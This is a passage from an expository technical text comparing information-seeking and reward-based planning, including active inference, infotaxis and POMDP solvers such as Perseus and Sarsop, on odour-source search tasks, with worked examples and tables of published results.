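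Some non-linear rules do satisfy all the conditions. One is the logarithm of an average of exponentials,

$$F_\theta[Z] = \frac{1}{\theta}\ln \mathbb{E}\big[e^{\theta Z}\big],$$

which penalises risk when θ is negative. With θ = −0.5, the predator at even odds scores an immediate strike at −8.6 and one look followed by a strike at −6.4. It therefore looks for the sake of reward alone, and a Bellman recursion can still find the plan.

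### Applying the conditions to active inference

Information gain satisfies the conditions when the belief is the state, because it depends on the current belief and action, the agent adds it up over time, and the planner averages it over possible observations. It can be computed recursively even though it is a nonlinear function of the belief. The same is true of any belief-dependent reward with these properties.

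An objective that depends on how outcomes are spread across branches causes more difficulty. Suppose an agent sees a coin toss and then goes left or right, and its objective is to maximise the entropy of its final position, as calculated before the toss. The best plan is to go left after heads and right after tails, which gives an entropy of 0.693 nats. But once the coin has landed, going left and going right both have zero entropy. A planner working backwards would therefore have no reason to choose different directions in the two branches, and could go left in both.

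Adding the coin's result to the state doesn't help, because the right choice after heads depends on what the agent would have done after tails. The planner would need to treat the whole distribution over branches as the state and choose a rule for all the branches together. Wei's open-loop belief MDP is a simple case of this approach, with a single predicted distribution at each step and the same action in every branch. Sophisticated inference avoids this problem by scoring risk and ambiguity separately within each branch.

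In their appendix on active inference, Rosas and colleagues explain that updated beliefs satisfy the dynamics condition, and that scoring expected free energy step by step makes the plan consistent over time. Their description of sophisticated inference as using an open-loop policy is misleading, because its later actions depend on the outcomes in the search tree.

The appendix also shows how to convert rewards into probabilities. If the preferred probability of a history is proportional to the exponential of its return, then maximising expected return is the same as minimising the cross-entropy between predicted and preferred histories. This covers only the reward part of expected free energy. The preference for information is a separate term, and the conversion does not explain why an agent should have it.

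Malekzadeh and Plataniotis (2022), in *Active Inference and Reinforcement Learning*, had already derived a Bellman equation for expected free energy over beliefs. They wanted to extend active inference to problems with an unlimited horizon and continuous states, observations and actions, where listing every action sequence is impossible. With the sign reversed so that higher values are better, their optimality equation has the form

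$$V(b) = \max_{\pi}\,\mathbb{E}_{a \sim \pi}\Big[w_R\,\rho(b,a) + w_I\,IG(b,a) - w_H \ln \pi(a \mid b) + \gamma\,\mathbb{E}_o V(b^{a,o})\Big].$$

Unlike Wei's equation, it uses the belief after each possible observation. The regularity conditions require that the sets of states, actions, observations and rewards are closed and bounded, and that the transition, observation and reward functions do not change too abruptly.

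The third weight, w_H, rewards randomness in the agent's choice of action. Different settings of the weights give familiar agents.

| Reward, w_R | Information, w_I | Randomness, w_H | Resulting agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | Bayes-optimal |
| 1 | 1/λ | 0 | Recursive active inference that always takes the best-scoring action |
| 1 | 0 | Above 0 | Reward-seeking agent that also prefers varied actions |

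Malekzadeh and Plataniotis include a bonus for randomness to encourage exploration and to stop the policy from settling too early on a single action, but this bonus can also distract the agent from its task. If the predator has two equivalent ways of waiting and w_H is 1, choosing between them at random earns a bonus of 0.693 per step, more than the penalty of 0.5. With a discount factor of 0.99, waiting forever would be worth 19.3, compared with 10 for a certain catch, so even a predator that knew where the prey was would almost always put off striking.

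## Comparing information-seeking and reward-based searchers on the tracking of odours

The prey problem is small enough to solve by hand, so it shows how each objective works but not how much the choice between them matters in a larger task. Researchers have measured the effect of that choice on a searcher that tracks a smell, such as a moth looking for a mate or a robot looking for a gas leak. They compared a searcher that seeks only information with one that follows an approximate solution to Bellman's equation over beliefs. Both had the same sensor, and the researchers counted how many steps each took to reach the source.

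In still air, a searcher can follow the rising concentration to the source. Turbulence breaks the odour into patches separated by clean air, so a distant searcher may smell nothing for a long time, and the local concentration gives little information about the direction of the source.

### The infotaxis rule

Vergassola, Villermaux and Shraiman (2007), in *'Infotaxis' as a strategy for searching without gradients*, proposed a search rule for these conditions. In their model, the source releases detectable particles that spread at random and last a limited time. In three dimensions without wind, a searcher of size a at distance d from the source makes an average of

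$$\mu(d) = \frac{a\,\eta\,\Delta t}{d}\,e^{-d/\lambda}$$

detections, or hits, in a time step Δt. Here η is the rate at which the source emits particles, and λ is the typical distance a particle travels in its lifetime. The number of hits follows a Poisson distribution, so the chance of at least one is 1 − e^(−μ). If aηΔt is one cell width and λ is five, this chance is 56% at a distance of one cell and 1.3% at ten.

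The searcher knows the model and its own position, and its belief gives a probability for each cell that might contain the source. After a step with k hits, it multiplies each cell's probability by μ^k e^(−μ), where μ is the expected number of hits if the source is in that cell. It also sets the probability of the cell it has just checked to zero and rescales the rest to sum to one. Even a step without a hit makes nearby cells less likely.

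An infotactic searcher moves wherever it expects the largest fall in entropy. For a move to cell j, the expected fall is

$$IG(j) = P(j)\,H + [1-P(j)]\sum_k \rho_k(j)\,[H - H_k(j)],$$

where H is the current entropy, ρ_k(j) is the probability of k hits at j if the source is not there, and H_k(j) is the entropy after those hits. The first term covers the chance of finding the source, which removes all uncertainty. The second covers what the searcher learns if it doesn't find it. Vergassola and colleagues conclude that the rule combines heading for the source with gathering evidence, although it contains no reward for arriving and no penalty for time.

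### One step on a small grid

Suppose a searcher is in cell 3 of a row of five cells, numbered from the left. Its belief assigns the source a probability of 0.4 of being in cell 2, 0.3 in cell 4 and 0.3 in cell 5. For simplicity, each sniff gives either a hit or nothing. The chance of a hit is 0.9 one cell from the source, 0.2 at two cells and zero at three. The current entropy of this belief is 1.089 nats.

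If the searcher moves left, it finds the source with probability 0.4. Otherwise cells 4 and 5 remain.

1. A hit can only come from a source in cell 4, so it would settle the matter. Its probability is 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.06.
2. Finding neither the source nor a hit has probability 0.24 + 0.30 = 0.54. The belief is then 0.444 for cell 4 and 0.556 for cell 5, with an entropy of 0.687.
3. The expected entropy is 0.54 × 0.687 = 0.371, so the information gain is 1.089 − 0.371 = 0.718.

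The same calculation for a move to the right gives a gain of 0.798. The table splits each gain into the two terms of the formula and also lists the shortest achievable mean search time after each first move.

| Move | Chance of finding the source | Gain from finding it | Gain from not finding it | Total gain | Mean steps to the source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left | 0.4 | 0.44 | 0.28 | 0.72 | 2.50 |
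| Right | 0.3 | 0.33 | 0.47 | 0.80 | 2.38 |

The infotactic searcher moves right, away from the most probable cell, because a sniff in cell 4 distinguishes well between the other two possibilities. Moving right is also the faster choice.

The rule can choose badly. Suppose the searcher is in cell 2, and the source is in cell 1 with probability 0.1 or in cell 5 with probability 0.9. Moving left would reveal which cell holds the source, a gain of 0.325 nats. Moving right leads to cell 3, which is two cells from both candidates, so a sniff there would not help tell them apart. The infotactic searcher therefore moves left. Even if it then went straight to cell 5 whenever cell 1 was empty, it would need 4.6 steps on average, compared with 3.4 for trying cell 5 first.

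After moving left and finding nothing, the information-seeking searcher would also have no reason to go to cell 5. It would be certain that the source was there, so its entropy would be zero and no move could reduce it.

### How much time infotaxis loses

Loisy and Eloy (2021), in *Searching for a source without gradients*, tested infotaxis on grids of one to four dimensions without wind. This is the hardest case, because without wind a hit does not indicate the direction of the source. Every search began with a hit, and every move counted as one step.

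The policy used for comparison came from a neural network trained to estimate how many steps remained from any belief. Training reduced the mismatch between the two sides of Bellman's equation at the beliefs that the current policy visited. The network was enlarged until the policy stopped improving, which suggests that the policy was close to optimal but doesn't prove it. The computation was feasible only in one and two dimensions.

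In one dimension, the learned policies reduced the mean search time by roughly 20% to 50% compared with infotaxis. In two dimensions, the reduction was usually 5% to 10%, and at most 16%. The learned policies failed to find the source in fewer than one search in a million, and infotaxis in fewer than one in a thousand in almost every setting. The exceptions were mostly searches with so many hits that the searcher located the source from a distance and then had nothing left to learn. Simple rules that ignore uncertainty, including the most-likely-state heuristic, typically failed in more than 1% of searches and sometimes in more than 10%.

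The number of dimensions matters because it changes the paths the searchers take. On a line, an infotactic searcher that gets no further hits goes all the way to one end before it turns round. The learned policy goes back and forth around the starting point, a little further each time, so it checks the most likely cells on both sides first. In two dimensions, both searchers spiral outwards. Loisy and Eloy add that uncertainty is larger in higher dimensions, so the searcher spends more of its time on steps where it should reduce uncertainty.

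Wind makes the gap in two dimensions larger. In *Optimal policies for Bayesian olfactory search in turbulent flows* (Heinonen, Biferale and colleagues, 2022), the searcher starts downwind of the source on an 81 × 41 grid. Heinonen and colleagues used Perseus, a solver that updates the value function only at a sample of beliefs. They collected this sample of 45,000 beliefs by running infotaxis, because random movement rarely produces the beliefs a good searcher encounters.

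When searches started 49 steps from the source and the emission rate was moderate, the Perseus policy took 88 steps on average and infotaxis took 125. About one Perseus search in 20,000 failed to reach the source within 10,000 steps, while no infotaxis search failed. Heinonen and colleagues describe infotaxis as too safe, because it rarely takes very long but also rarely reaches the source quickly.

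A small change recovers most of the lost time. Loisy and Eloy's space-aware infotaxis chooses the move with the lowest expected value of

$$J = \log_2\!\Big(D + 2^{H-1} - \tfrac12\Big),$$

where D is the expected distance to the source and H is the entropy in bits. The expression in brackets is a rough estimate of the remaining search time. For example, with eight equally likely cells at an average distance of 5, it is 5 + 4 − 0.5 = 8.5 steps. Because the formula expresses both distance and uncertainty in steps, the designer doesn't have to choose an exchange rate between them. In all the cases where Loisy and Eloy had a learned policy to compare it with, this rule came very close. In the windy task it took 93 steps, against 88 for Perseus.

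Loisy and Heinonen (2023), in *Deep reinforcement learning for the olfactory search POMDP*, then compared the neural network with Perseus and with Sarsop, another solver that works on a sample of beliefs. Sarsop builds a tree of the beliefs that good actions can reach and discards branches it can prove are worse. The table shows the results of the best policy they found for each task.

| Task | Grid | Mean hits during the search | Mean steps | Steps within which 99% of searches succeed |
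|---|---|---|---|---|
| No wind, small | 19 × 19 | 1.7 | 13.2 | 79 |
| No wind, large | 53 × 53 | 10 | 34 | 152 |
| Wind, occasional hits | 81 × 41 | 6 | 63 | 274 |
| Wind, almost no hits | 81 × 41 | 1.6 | 217 | 1,331 |

The neural network was best on the first three tasks, where space-aware infotaxis was again very close. On the fourth, the network did worse than plain infotaxis, and Loisy and Heinonen could not establish why. A policy trained on Bellman's equation is therefore limited by the quality of its approximation. These policies must also be computed in advance, which takes a couple of hours with Sarsop and up to several days with the network, whereas infotaxis needs no advance computation.

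### When the model of the odour is wrong

In most of these tests, the searcher's model matched the simulated odour exactly. *Limits on the performance of Infotaxis under inaccurate modelling of the environment* (2014) reports that infotaxis tolerates moderate errors in the model's parameters, but that its success rate drops quickly when the searcher badly overestimates or underestimates them.

Heinonen and colleagues (2022) made the same comparison for several policies, using searchers whose model of the wind and the spread of the odour was wrong. In the more turbulent world, the odour spread twice as fast and the wind was half as strong as in the searcher's model. In the less turbulent world, the odour spread half as fast and the wind was twice as strong. The table shows the mean number of steps each policy took beyond the shortest path, which is 49 steps. Thompson sampling (fourth row)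 draws a possible source location at random from the belief, heads for it for up to ten steps, and then draws again.

| Policy | Correct model | More turbulent than believed | Less turbulent than believed | Failures, more turbulent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perseus | 39 | 349 | 91 | 2.6% |
| Space-aware infotaxis | 44 | 179 | 80 | 0% |
| Infotaxis | 76 | 175 | 120 | 0.01% |
| Thompson sampling | 77 | 262 | 105 | 0% |
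| QMDP | 98 | 1,852 | 231 | 0.9% |

The Perseus policy was the fastest with a correct model, but in the more turbulent world it wasted about twice as many steps as infotaxis and failed far more often. Committing early works well only if the belief is accurate. Infotaxis is more cautious, which slows it down when the model is correct but protects it in the more turbulent world. Perseus's performance dropped much less in the less turbulent world, so Heinonen and colleagues suggest that a designer who doesn't know the conditions should assume more turbulence when computing a policy.

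In real turbulence, odour travels in filaments and puffs, so one hit makes another more likely. The usual belief update treats hits as independent, which causes another kind of error. In the prey problem, for example, if a predator's second look always repeated the error of the first, two reports of "left" would justify a belief of only 0.9. A predator that assumed independent errors would raise its belief to 0.988 and strike too confidently.

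Vergassola and colleagues ran infotaxis on recorded images of dye mixing in a turbulent flow. It still found the source, but took twice as long as it would have with independent hits.

Heinonen, Biferale and colleagues (2025) ran a fuller test in *Exploring Bayesian olfactory search in realistic turbulent flows*. They simulated the motion of a fluid and millions of particles in it, and measured how often a searcher in each position would get a hit. They used these frequencies to compute a policy with Sarsop, and ran it in the simulated flow. They compared it with policies ranging from pure infotaxis to purely minimising the expected distance, and reported the best of these for each condition.

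With wind, the Sarsop policy generally reached the source first, although its calculation ignored the correlations between hits. Without wind, where those correlations are strongest, the best policy in the infotaxis range beat it at all five correlation strengths that Heinonen and colleagues tested. Pure infotaxis was the best policy at three of the five. They explain that the belief is far from the truth in the windless case, so a searcher should not rely on it too heavily.

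Telling the searcher how each hit depends on the one before usually made the Sarsop policy 5% to 15% faster, but it still didn't catch up in the windless case. The best sniffing rate was about one sniff per move. With more sniffs, the searcher failed more often because it became confident about the wrong location.

Searchers in a group can find the source of an odour sooner if they behave differently from one another. In *Policy heterogeneity improves collective olfactory search in 3-D turbulence*, Piro, Heinonen and colleagues (2025) simulated groups whose members shared a single belief. Groups that mixed infotactic searchers with searchers heading for the expected source arrived at least 25% sooner than groups using only space-aware infotaxis. In the best group of ten, only two headed for the expected source, and one of those two arrived first in 63% of searches. Identical searchers tended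 to cluster and smell the same patch of odour, but their shared belief was updated as if each hit were separate evidence. When Piro and colleagues instead generated the hits from the searchers' own model, the advantage of mixed groups shrank considerably.

### Finding the source and knowing where it is

Infotaxis does well partly because the task suits it. The searcher finds the source by entering its cell, which also removes all uncertainty about where the source is. Hits are more frequent near the source, so searching for information tends to lead there. The searcher sniffs with every move without an extra penalty, so it never has to decide whether a sniff is worth one. Its belief covers only the source's location, so it can't be drawn to irrelevant information, such as the coin near the burrows.

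Vergassola and colleagues give a further reason for reducing entropy. They show that the expected search time is at least e^(H−1), where H is the entropy in nats, which suggests that a quick search requires low entropy. Loisy and Eloy object that this bound holds only if the searcher gets no further hits. On a 10 × 10 grid with every cell equally likely, the bound is 37 steps, but a searcher near the middle that learned the source's location from its first sniff would need only about six.

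Infotaxis is fast because it looks one step ahead and takes information as early as it can. Total information gain cannot explain its speed. By the telescoping result, a fast policy and a slow one that both always find a fixed source have the same total gain, since both end with zero entropy. A planner that looked ahead without limit and counted only information would therefore score the two equally.

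Loisy and Eloy's tests of longer planning fit this account. As they let infotaxis plan more steps ahead, the search time first fell and then levelled off or rose again, usually without reaching the optimum. In one small two-dimensional task, planning five steps ahead was worse than planning one.

For the same reason, an information bonus would not change the choices of a reward-based planner with an unlimited horizon and no discounting. Odour tracking with a fixed source can therefore show that information gain usefully guides a short-sighted searcher, but not whether information should be rewarded for its own sake.

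An animal's path also doesn't show whether it is seeking information or reward. Vergassola and colleagues note that infotactic searchers zigzag across the wind much as moths do, but warn that similar paths need not have similar causes. In the 2022 study by Heinonen and colleagues, every policy sometimes produced these zigzags, including the one computed to minimise arrival time.

When an odour source moves, a searcher can locate it without being able to catch it. *Olfactory pursuit* (Carbone, Piro and colleagues, 2026) simulates a target that moves in a straight line, stops, and picks a new direction. The searcher and the target move at the same speed, so a searcher that follows directly behind may know exactly where the target is and still get no closer until it turns. To intercept the target, the searcher has to predict where it is going, so the searcher's belief covers the target's velocity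 as well as its position.

Carbone and colleagues computed a near-optimal policy with Sarsop on a 51 × 51 grid and averaged the search times over 10,000 episodes. Infotaxis was only slightly slower than this policy when the target turned often and so stayed near its starting point. But when the target kept its direction for a long time, infotaxis did little better than a random walk that ignored the smell.

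They then combined infotaxis with the QMDP score:

$$a = \arg\max_a\big[\,w\,Q_{QMDP}(b,a) - (1-w)\,\mathbb{E}[H \mid a]\,\big].$$

The QMDP score adds an estimate of how long the capture will take, which infotaxis lacks. With a suitable weight w, the combination came close to the near-optimal policy at most persistence times, with a noticeable gap only when the target kept its direction for about five steps. For the most persistent targets, the best weight was 0.9, and the combined rule improved on infotaxis by about 70%. The best weight was lower for targets that turned more often, so choosing w requires some knowledge of how the target moves.
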